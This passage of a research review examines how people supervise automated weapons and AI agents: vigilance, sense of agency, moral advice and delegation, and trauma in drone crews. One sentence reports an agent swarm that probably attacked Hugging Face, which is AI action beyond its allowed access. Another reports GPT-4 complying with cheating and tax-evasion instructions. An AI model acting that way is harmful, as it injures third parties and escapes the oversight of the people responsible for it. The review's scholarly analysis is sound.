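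Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong key by mistake. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. They argued that people had pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit before they could stop themselves. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the problem when the pictures were harder to search. Weapons displays may be anywhere from easy to hard to search, but a button for withdrawing an approval would be useful only before the weapon fires.

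Flagging could reduce this problem as well as save time. In the example, 20% of flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% of randomly chosen ones, so the officer would find errors four times as often, which should help to keep her looking. But the errors left among the unflagged cases would be rarer than before, and so easier to miss.

The officer can also stop paying attention to the flags. Sixteen of the 20 are false alarms, even though the flagging can quadruple the number of errors she finds. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, had students respond to alarms while doing another task. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were genuine. If the officer did the same, she would check only four of the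 20 flagged cases and find 0.8 errors an hour, slightly fewer than if she had no flags and checked 20 cases at random.

Ignoring some alarms is sensible when the benefit of answering them doesn't justify the time and effort. But answering alarms only as often as they are right is a poor policy. If an alarm is right a quarter of the time and nothing else distinguishes the genuine ones, it is worth answering either every time or never. When a missed error may kill someone and a check takes three minutes, the officer should nearly always answer.

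### People who supervise AI agents

Many people now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

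In weapons terminology, these users were moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The higher rate of interruptions suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they caught a larger share of the agent's mistakes, because the number of mistakes is unknown. They may also have been giving the agent harder work. A programmer can usually undo an agent's error, so she has less reason than an officer to insist on approving each step.

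A fault can go unnoticed for much longer when hundreds of agents run at once. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of its agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026; OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Feeling less as the numbers rise

An officer who approves strikes all day may also come to feel less about each one. The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people's emotional response does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, an effect he calls psychic numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued saving those lives more highly in a camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000.

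Related experiments compare one identified victim with statistics about many. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, let people donate part of five dollars they had just earned. Those who read about a hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, and those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) reported in *Compassion Fade* that feeling and donations can begin to fall when there are two children instead of one.

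The evidence has since weakened. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the available studies in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the main comparison from the 2007 donation experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. This failed replication counts most directly against the claim about identified victims. People could still be insensitive to the difference between 4,500 deaths and 9,000, which is a separate and, on the whole, more plausible claim.

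No published experiment seems to have tested either claim on people watching a machine act. Findings about charity may not carry over to weapons, because donors decide whether to help strangers, while a supervisor decides whether to let a machine kill them. Donors also read about all the victims at once, whereas the officer sees her targets one after another, so repetition may affect her more than large numbers do. Weaker feelings might not make her checks worse, since strong ones could distract her. Researchers could test this by varying how many people appear to be at risk in a targeting simulator, keeping the software's error rate the same, and recording both what supervisors feel and how many errors they catch.

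## Experiments on felt responsibility and moral judgement

An officer who approves a machine's proposal to fire may feel afterwards that the machine did the killing. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an event through one's own action the sense of agency. Her sense of agency can differ from what she actually caused and from what she could fairly be held responsible for. If working with a machine weakens this feeling, she might take less care over the next approval, or she might only be less troubled afterwards. Experimenters have measured the feeling in several ways, and some have also looked at whether people's decisions change with it.

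### Asking people and timing them

The obvious method is to ask people how much they felt they caused something. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. People may also adjust their answers to fit what is expected, as an officer asked about a death might, knowing what a good officer is supposed to say.

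Another method, called intentional binding, relies on how people perceive time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone after a short delay, and estimates the delay. People usually judge it to be shorter when they pressed the key deliberately than when something else moved their finger. If the true delay is half a second, she might say 0.4 seconds after a deliberate press and 0.5 after an involuntary one. Researchers take the shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. She is unlikely to guess what her estimates reveal, so she can't easily distort them deliberately.

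Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) summarises the debate. Some experiments have found binding between two events when one caused the other but nobody intended either. One found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, though a later study contradicts it. Binding may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, whether or not people feel that they caused it themselves. Defenders reply that binding is still a useful measure if researchers compare conditions that differ in intention but not in causation.

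Automation makes it hard to vary a person's intention and her causal role separately. The more a machine does, the less her key press contributes to the result, so the two shrink together.

### Felt control in a flight task

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. A message 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message. After every nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

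At the lowest level of automation, participants chose the heading, dialled it in and pressed the button themselves. At the next level, software chose the heading, and at the third it also dialled the heading in. At the highest level, software did all three steps and participants only watched. With each increase in automation, participants felt less like the cause and judged the delay to be longer, which implies weaker binding.

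The level at which participants only pressed the button most closely resembles having a human in the loop. Nothing happened until they pressed it, so they had as much power to prevent the manoeuvre as someone who had planned it, but they felt less like its cause. An officer who approves a target that software has found and selected may feel the same.

Much of the decline in the ratings shows only that people knew how little they had done. The binding result is less obvious but also has weaknesses. Participants at the highest level of automation had no button press to time, so they judged the gap between the machine's signal and the message, which is a different task. Automation also made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures. But each person's correlation rests on only four points, one for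 each level, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly.

The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the experiment as showing that automation weakens people's perception of cause and effect and their sense of agency. A follow-up, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, suggests that operators' sense of control also depends on the system's reliability.

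### Belgian cadets deciding whether to attack

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prevel and colleagues applied the same two measures to a decision about killing. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators looking at a radar-like grid. A hundred grey cells each stood for ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of trials a white cell stood for an enemy. If a cadet held fire when an enemy was present, the enemy would kill five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby.

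The difficult trials placed 10, 20 or 30 allies close to the enemy. Their chance of dying in an attack ranged from 10% at the edge of the danger zone to 50% right beside the enemy. The other trials had either no enemy or no ally within range.

Each cadet did three blocks of 45 trials. In one, she could click on the enemy to see the danger zone. In another, she also saw a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. In the third, she saw the zone and a yes-or-no recommendation, which always favoured the choice with fewer expected allied deaths. The cadets did not know how the software generated the recommendations.

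Cadets attacked in 99.5% of trials with an enemy and no risk, 0.8% of trials with no enemy, and 54.2% of the difficult ones. The kind of assistance did not significantly change how often they attacked. Salatino and colleagues had expected more attacks as the machine did more, and they suggest that the task may have made the expected losses too easy to calculate.

A simpler reason the attack rate hardly moved is that the cadets already attacked in about half of the difficult trials, and a cadet who followed every recommendation would do the same. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, for example, an attack kills six allies on average, compared with five if the cadet holds fire, so the software recommends holding fire. Across all 15 combinations of numbers and risks, attacking is better in seven, holding fire is better in seven, and they are equal in one. The advice could therefore change many individual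 decisions without changing the attack rate.

A better measure is how often cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses. Over all trials, they did so 94.1% of the time with only the danger zone, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was statistically significant. Since the cadets almost always chose correctly in the easy trials, most of that difference probably comes from the difficult ones, where it would amount to perhaps ten percentage points. The software never recommended the option with higher expected losses, so the experiment can't show whether cadets would have followed bad advice.

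After each block, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 (none) to 100 (entire). The average fell from 84 with only the danger zone to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the last two averages didn't differ significantly. Even 59 is about four-fifths of the way up the scale, so the cadets still considered the decisions largely their own. Although they felt less responsible, there is no sign that they decided worse. A fall in felt responsibility is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that an officer has become careless.

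Binding followed a different pattern. Assistance had no significant effect on it, but it was about 28 milliseconds weaker in the difficult trials than in the easy ones. Salatino and colleagues had predicted stronger binding in the difficult trials, because an earlier study had found a stronger sense of agency in moral situations. They suggest that cadets may have disengaged from decisions that could kill people on their own side.

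The tone came 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the cadet confirmed her choice, and they admit that a programming flaw left these delays unevenly spread across the types of trial. By chance, one cadet's difficult trials could easily have had delays averaging 45 milliseconds longer than her other trials. If each cadet had her own random order, such differences would largely cancel out over 31 people, leaving an average difference of about eight milliseconds. But if everyone had the same order, the differences would not cancel out, and the flaw could explain the whole result.

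### Aggressive and conservative advice

A follow-up with cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), changed the advice. The cadets had no AI support in one block, an aggressive AI in another, and a conservative AI in a third. Unlike balanced advice, advice that leans one way can shift the attack rate, and it influenced the cadets' decisions in the difficult trials.

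Cadets said they felt less responsible with either AI, aggressive or conservative, than with none. This suggests that any adviser may make a decision feel shared. If people gave up responsibility only to excuse themselves for killing, we would expect the effect mainly with the aggressive AI. A wish to excuse themselves could still play some part, since holding fire also led to allied deaths in the original task.

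This time binding was stronger in the difficult trials, the reverse of the earlier result. The new result is probably more reliable, because it matches the original prediction and the earlier one has a known flaw. But when two similar experiments produce opposite effects, neither is a good basis for claims about weapons crews.

In the 2025 study, people reported less responsibility when an AI gave advice. Binding, an implicit measure of their sense of agency, rose when the decision was morally difficult, so that rise is not evidence that AI advice increases implicit agency.

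### A partner that might act first

Le and colleagues did find that the same change moved the two measures in opposite directions. In their online task, a circle grew on the screen and participants pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling face they knew was an artificial partner, which could also stop the circle. Bobby was programmed to act in at most 30% of trials, and only once the circle was close to its full size.

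In the first experiment (123 participants after exclusions), people rated their control over the outcome at 63 out of 100 with Bobby and 69 alone. In the second (102 participants), they rated it at 62 and 72. Yet binding was stronger with Bobby. People judged the delay between their action and its effect to be 91% of its true length with Bobby and 98% alone in the first experiment, and 84% and 89% in the second. These comparisons cover only trials in which the participant did the stopping.

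The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. People then rated their control almost the same as when they worked alone, and clearly higher than when Bobby could act. This is good evidence that people feel less in control when a partner might act, and that being watched is not enough to produce that feeling.

The evidence on binding is weaker. With Bobby watching, people judged the delay to be 87% of its true length, between the other two conditions and not significantly different from either. The data therefore don't establish Le and colleagues' conclusion that binding increases only if Bobby can act. Even the difference between working with Bobby and working alone is modest. Together, the two experiments make an effect only about three times as likely as no effect.

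In a news article, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, Dolan (2026) writes that people's "unconscious brain activity" showed them tracking their own actions more closely. But the experiments recorded key presses and ratings, not brain activity.

### Why the measures might disagree

Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how people consciously divide up responsibility, while binding reflects a more automatic link between an action and its effect. When Bobby is present, a participant has to think about what he might do, which makes her feel less in control, but she may also need to keep closer track of which effects are hers. She also has more choice, because she can leave the key press to Bobby, whereas alone she must press the key herself to avoid the worst loss. Earlier research links having more options to stronger binding.

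If this is right, an officer could say "the machine did it" while some part of her mind had registered the shot as hers. That might affect how she feels months later, but none of these experiments followed anyone for that long. If the critics of binding are right, the results from the two methods don't conflict, because only one of the methods measures agency.

Other studies in which people worked with a partner add to the doubt about binding. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with a human, a humanoid robot or a bare servomotor, and their implicit sense of agency fell sharply with the servomotor. Ratings are more consistent. In three experiments in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar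 or a computer program.

| Study | Comparison | Reported control or responsibility | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | More automation | Lower | Weaker |
| *Fire! Do Not Fire!* | More machine assistance | Lower | No significant change |
| *Fire! Do Not Fire!* | Difficult rather than easy trials | Rated only once per block | Weaker (possible timing flaw) |
| *Influence of AI behavior* | Difficult rather than easy trials | The reported fall was with AI advice | Stronger |
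| Le and colleagues | A partner who could act | Lower | Stronger |
| *Modulations of one's sense of agency* | A servomotor as partner | The study's agency measure was timing | Weaker |

People fairly reliably report feeling less in control, or less responsible, when a machine shares the work. Binding has increased in some experiments and decreased in others, so it would be unwise to use it to judge whether a weapons display preserves an officer's sense of responsibility.

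### Moral advice after three months together

Most experiments introduce the machine minutes before it gives advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) first had 62 American military cadets get to know an assistant over three months of command-and-control exercises. The assistant helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets were randomly assigned either a robot with a humanlike face (41 cadets) or a human (21 cadets).

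The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about six million deaths. At the other, all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with about four million deaths. Each cadet chose first alone, then after the assistant recommended in writing that she minimise total deaths, and finally after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

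After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, including 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 (93%) changed their answer again. Tossell and colleagues conclude that a robot can influence moral decisions as much as a human can. But with groups this small, the true rates for the robot and the human could differ by about 26 percentage points in either direction.

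Holbrook and colleagues' robot gave an opinion on a factual question, whether a building held enemies or civilians, while this assistant gave an opinion on whose lives to put first. No sensor reading could have shown the assistant's opinion to be wrong, so neither "automation bias" nor "over-reliance" quite describes what the cadets did.

It isn't clear how much of the change the advice caused. Every cadet had to answer three times, and no group did so without advice. People who hear a question again may suspect that their first answer was wrong, or may just think harder. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain why the robot and the human appeared equally influential, since nearly all the changes were in the recommended direction, but it may well account for some of the 48%.

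Every cadet also received the advice in the same order. The cadets initially leaned towards protecting civilians, so the first recommendation pulled them away from their own view and the second let them return to it. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound". The 93% could reflect the influence of the second recommendation, or the cadets' relief at having a reason to return to their original view. Giving half of them the civilian-protecting advice first would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If people always follow the most recent advice, those cadets would have ended up willing to sacrifice more civilians.

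Among the 32 cadets who had not changed their choice after the first recommendation, only about six changed it after the second. Some people may be more easily swayed than others, or some of the 32 may already have chosen to spare every civilian and so could not spare any more after the second recommendation.

Tossell and colleagues also say that nearly half of the 30 cadets who first changed their answers adopted a lasting change, because 14 of them did not return to their original choice. "Lasting" here means until the end of the questionnaire. Few of these changes can have been an effect of the first recommendation, because only one cadet in the whole sample ended up less protective of civilians than she began. At least 13 of the 14 therefore ended up more protective, and those changes came from the second recommendation or from further thought.

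The cadets' explanations show that people can distrust an adviser and still move towards its advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Remarks about simply following the assistant never exceeded 8% of responses. Most cadets gave reasons of their own, such as fewer deaths or soldiers' duty to take risks for civilians. A commander who asked them why they had changed their minds would have heard moral arguments, with little sign that a machine had prompted them.

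The experiment can't show whether three months of familiarity with the robot made any difference, because no group received the advice from a robot it had just met.

### Handing the act to a machine

A person who takes advice from a machine still acts herself, whereas a person who delegates tells the machine what she wants and lets it act, as a commander does when she activates an autonomous weapon. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff describe machines in this second role as moral proxies, which people can use to disguise or carry out questionable behaviour. Researchers often use the term "moral distance" for the sense of being removed from the consequences of one's actions.

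The largest experiments on this concern cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they gave a machine exact rules for reporting each roll. About half were honest when they chose example data for the machine to learn from, and about 15% were when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

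Köbis and colleagues attribute this to vague instructions, which let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. The dial may exaggerate the effect. It had seven settings, and if only the most accurate one counted as honest, someone choosing at random would have been honest one time in seven, or 14%. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants who used the dial cheated as much as they could, far more than random choice would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly.

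These results show that people behave worse when they can delegate vaguely, but not that it matters whether the delegate is a machine. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI, and found no evidence that participants asked the AI to cheat more often. About a quarter of the instructions were dishonest by the writers' own account, similar to the rate with exact rules.

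Machines and people differed more in how they responded. When the instructions called for full cheating at dice, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, although the humans lost money by refusing. In a tax-evasion game, the figures were 61% and 26%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the comparison suggests that giving orders to a machine could remove the chance that a subordinate refuses.

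In *AI assistants encourage dishonesty and are more likely than humans to carry out unethical instructions*, a summary for the Max Planck Society, Rahwan (2025) reports that many participants later wanted to take back the tasks they had delegated. So delegating does not necessarily leave people comfortable, even when they gain from it.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found a similar pattern with generosity. People who could share money with a stranger gave less if they involved an AI in the decision, and those who thought the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, some may have wanted to give less from the start.

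Giving orders to people can have a similar effect. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they carried out orders than when they chose freely. So did those who gave the orders, compared with when they acted themselves. In a chain of command, an attack might therefore go ahead without anyone strongly feeling that they caused it, even without a machine.

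A commander rarely tells an autonomous weapon to kill a particular person. She sets an area, a type of target and perhaps a level of confidence, which is more like turning the dial than writing a rule for each roll. The cheating experiments give some reason to worry that she would accept more risk to civilians this way than if she had to approve each death. But the participants stood to gain only a few cents by breaking a rule that most of them respected, whereas a commander has different motives and might do far more harm.

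### Killing insects

Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which people kill one another, so some psychologists have used insects. Rutchick and colleagues (2017), in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior*, found that people killed more insects when technology put them at a distance from the killing. Killing insects is closer to using a weapon than cheating at dice is, because the participants believed that something would die. But autonomy can also take away the choice of target, even from a soldier standing next to the gun, whereas a drone pilot still chooses her target from far away.

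An earlier paper, *Killing Begets Killing* (Martens and colleagues, 2007), tested whether killing makes further killing easier. Participants used a machine that appeared to grind up insects, and those who had first killed more went on to kill more when they could set their own pace. One explanation is that people justify what they have already done by doing it again. If that applied to weapons, an officer might give her tenth approval more easily than her first, even if the evidence was weaker.

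Both findings come from situations very different from an officer's decision. Most people have killed insects and think little of it, whereas killing a person breaks one of the strongest rules they know. An officer also has orders, colleagues and legal duties, which could make repeated killing easier or harder. The participants in these studies did the killing themselves. An officer who lets a machine kill ten times may have less to justify to herself, or may get used to it.

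### Watching without acting

*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, lists four roles in which a machine can influence people's ethical behaviour: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. The Belgian software and the American robot were advisers, Bobby was a partner, and the machine that reported die rolls was a delegate. An autonomous weapon is a delegate of the commander who activates it. It may have none of these roles for the supervisor who watches it, unless she starts to treat its choices as a model for her own.

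Several of the experiments included people who only watched. At Berberian and colleagues' highest level of automation, the aircraft avoided the conflict by itself. Le and colleagues' participants watched some circles stop on their own, and rated their control over those at 32 out of 100, although they had none. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, by Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, people watched a simple toy robot act, and the researchers used binding to test whether they felt a kind of agency on its behalf. According to the title, they did when they saw the robot as a social actor. A crew that has given its weapon a name and a personality might conceivably feel that its shots are partly their own.

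No machine in these experiments killed anything, even in a story. In the lethal tasks, including Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, participants always made the final choice. So the experiments don't test how watching a machine choose a target and kill it affects a person's moral judgement or sense of responsibility.

Such an experiment would need different measures. Binding depends on an action, and a supervisor on the loop who lets the weapon fire has not acted. Researchers could time the gap between the machine's signal and the explosion, as Berberian and colleagues did with their signal and message, but that would measure something else. Asking the supervisor whether she caused the death would also tell them little, because she could truthfully answer no and still believe she should have stopped it.

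## Clinical and survey studies of drone crews

Drone crews have watched real killing on screens for more than 20 years, and psychologists have studied them more than any other group that sees killing through a machine. The crews control their weapons themselves, so applying the findings to people who supervise autonomous weapons is an inference.

### What crews see and control

An American Predator or Reaper drone has a pilot, a sensor operator who works the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator. Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who interviewed crews, describes how they carry out a strike. Once the crew has permission to attack, the pilot flies the aircraft into position, selects a weapon and releases it. While the weapon is in the air, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if necessary, guides the weapon to it with a laser. Both watch the video throughout.

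According to C4ISRNET (2015), Campo found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but chose not to, because they thought the situation did not call for a strike or that it would cause too much collateral damage.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) estimate in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* that full-time crew members watch images of war for 30 to 50 hours a week. The psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm explained in Army Times (2026) that they may follow one target for weeks, months or sometimes years. *The Distance Paradox*, a paper on Reaper crews, calls this "visual intimacy". Weapons have tended to increase the distance between killers and the people they kill, but a Reaper's camera can make the target seem human again.

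US Army drone operators mostly do surveillance. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, describe them finding targets for other units and inspecting the dead and wounded after an attack. One type of Army drone, the Gray Eagle, also carries missiles. Operators may belong to the unit they watch over, so they may know the soldiers they see die.

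### How common PTSD is

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. People with PTSD relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge.

Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, has led most of the surveys, including *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019). Nelson and colleagues used Army records instead. Gal, Shelef and colleagues gave questionnaires to Israeli operators for *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016). They also summarise the result of *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, in which Wood, Chappelle and colleagues assessed American crews partly through clinical interviews.

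| Study | Participants | Method | PTSD | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 US Air Force crew members | Anonymous online checklist | 4.3% met the symptom criteria | None |
| *Combat and operational risk factors* | 715 US Air Force crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event | Online checklist | 6.15% met the symptom criteria | None |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 enlisted US Army operators | Diagnoses in medical and duty records, 2012–2014 | 3.26% had a diagnosis | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |
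| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | Questionnaires | No sign of clinical PTSD | None |
| Wood and colleagues | US Air Force crew members | Clinical interviews and other measures | No current cases due to remote warfare | None mentioned by Gal and colleagues |

The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is not a reliable source on how common psychological problems are among drone operators. It cites Nelson and colleagues for a PTSD incidence of 8.2% within 24 months among Army operators, but their paper gives 3.26% (93 of 2,856 operators) and doesn't contain the 8.2% figure. It also cites them as evidence that operators who carry out strikes have more burnout than those who only watch, but they neither measured burnout nor compared those groups. For some of its other claims about operators' symptoms, the review cites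 a study of young people with complex PTSD.

Nelson and colleagues adjusted their own data for differences such as age, aptitude scores and time since combat, and found that operators were 34% less likely than other soldiers to receive a PTSD diagnosis. But they also adjusted for whether soldiers had taken a PTSD screening test and how they scored. If drone work affects symptoms, it also affects those scores, so the 34% does not measure drone work's full effect.

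The comparison group was all other enlisted soldiers, 39% of whom had never deployed to combat. Among the drone operators, 58% had deployed, so some of their PTSD may have come from experiences other than operating drones. The study is fairly good evidence that Army operators did not have unusually high rates of diagnosed PTSD during those years, but the records stop while people are still serving, so it can't show how the operators fared later.

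### Why the rates differ

A checklist can identify people with PTSD who never went to a doctor, but it also flags some people who do not have it. Suppose 2% of crew members have PTSD, and a checklist identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It would flag about 4.5% of the crew, and only about a third of those flagged would have PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues note that an earlier review of Air Force medical records had found PTSD diagnoses in fewer than 1% of drone operators.

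The reported rate also depends on the threshold. In Chappelle and colleagues' survey, 4.3% of operators reported the pattern of symptoms that the diagnostic manual then required, but only 1.6% scored 50 or more out of 85, a common cut-off for high risk. In an earlier survey of 670 operators, 5% had reached that score. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that psychologists whom the Air Force had since placed in drone units might have helped, though the survey had also moved from paper to the web. A much lower threshold gives a more alarming figure, as in a study cited by The Hospitalist, where 45.7% of operators had at least one psychological symptom.

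Commanders emailed the 2014 survey to crews, who could complete it at their workstations. Some crew members may have doubted that it was anonymous and either not responded or hidden symptoms, because a mental health problem can stop a person from flying. Only 49% responded, and the response rate in the special operations command was 27%. If no nonrespondents had PTSD symptoms, the overall rate of symptoms would be about 2%. If nonrespondents were twice as likely as respondents to have them, it would be about 6.5%.

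The Israeli result depends heavily on who took part. The Israeli military selects its operators strictly, the 41 participants were volunteers from one base, and only about 30 of them completed each of the main PTSD questionnaires. Gal and colleagues also relied partly on comparing average scores with clinical cut-offs, which can hide individuals who are unwell. For example, the average depression score was well below the cut-off, yet nine of the 41 operators scored in the range for mild depression.

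The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. A 2023 review led by Norrholm, quoted in the Army Times article, found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among crews of manned aircraft. But Air Force records cited by Chappelle and colleagues showed similar rates of mental health problems in drone operators and in pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed.

### Shift work and long hours

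Drone crews often work long hours and switch between day and night shifts, which could make them ill whether or not they saw anyone die. In Chappelle and colleagues' final model, people who worked at least 51 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria as those who worked 30 to 50. People with more than two years in their post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as those with less.

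Long hours could harm people by exhausting them or by exposing them to more violence. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it used hours of surveillance as its measure of exposure and did not ask which traumatic events people had experienced. Neither association was statistically significant when the researchers included all the demographic and work variables.

Tiredness can produce some of the symptoms on the checklist, and nearly a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria had trouble sleeping. But meeting the criteria also required at least one symptom of reliving an event, such as disturbing dreams, and the checklist linked all the reliving symptoms to a stressful military experience. Shift work could therefore lead an already troubled operator to meet the criteria, but it should rarely be enough on its own.

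Gal and colleagues found more depression and stress among operators with over three years in the job, though their average depression score was in the normal range. They suggest that burnout could be the cause, since in Israel the pressure of the job grows with seniority. They also report that the most distressed crew members in Wood and colleagues' study did not consider remote warfare a significant cause of their distress. People can be wrong about why they feel bad, but this is some evidence that improving shift patterns would help.

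### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. A person can have it without reliving the event or feeling in danger. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, its symptoms include guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and a loss of meaning. The act need not break any rule, since an officer who lawfully approves a strike that kills a child may still believe she did something terrible.

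Xue and colleagues contend that drone operators often fall outside the definition of PTSD because nobody is threatening them. This overstates the difference between PTSD and moral injury. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, does not require a personal threat, and it counts repeated work-related exposure to gruesome details through a screen. PTSD and moral injury also frequently occur together. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.58 between them among Ukrainians exposed to the war, which means the severity of one accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variation in the other.

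Researchers often measure moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, which has nine items about wrongs people have seen or done and betrayals they have experienced. It measures exposure to such events better than it measures lasting distress. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on emergency workers, notes that researchers believe exposure to at least one such event is a precondition for moral injury. That doesn't mean everyone exposed is injured.

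Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, gave this scale to about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft (RPA). They divided the answers into witnessing wrongs, doing wrong oneself and betrayal. They also asked how often people had experienced 16 kinds of combat event through a screen. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility were especially strongly linked to moral injury, most of all to witnessing wrongs. Support from leaders was linked mainly to feeling less betrayed.

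The link with witnessing arises partly because the questions overlap. Someone who reports often watching civilians suffer will also tend to report witnessing wrongs. The survey questioned people only once, and Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that those with the worst experiences may already have left the job, which could distort the results in either direction.

### Firing, witnessing and being powerless

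The evidence on crews who have fired weapons comes mostly from interviews. About 74% of the pilots Campo interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. One crew member quoted by Lee (2019) had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper, and was surprised that his body reacted the same way, with a dry mouth and a sick feeling in his stomach. These accounts are good evidence against the idea that killing by drone feels like a video game, but they don't show that it makes people ill, because a strong reaction to killing someone is normal.

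The 2019 survey, *Combat and operational risk factors*, comes closest to separating the different experiences. Respondents were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria the more often they had seen the enemy kill civilian bystanders. They were also more likely to meet the criteria the more often they had felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death, whether or not they had anticipated the risk.

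Neither association proves a cause. People with PTSD often blame themselves, and the survey's checklist includes a question about blame. Feeling responsible might therefore be a result of PTSD rather than a cause of it. The survey's published summary also doesn't separate people who fired from those who only took part in the mission.

Intelligence analysts could provide better evidence about the effects of witnessing strikes, because they watch them without releasing the weapon. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the analysts who support remote operations suffer mental health injuries, and that some still had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military. "Mental health injuries" is a much broader category than PTSD, so the figure does not show that watching is worse than firing. Analysts may also feel responsible for what they told the crew.

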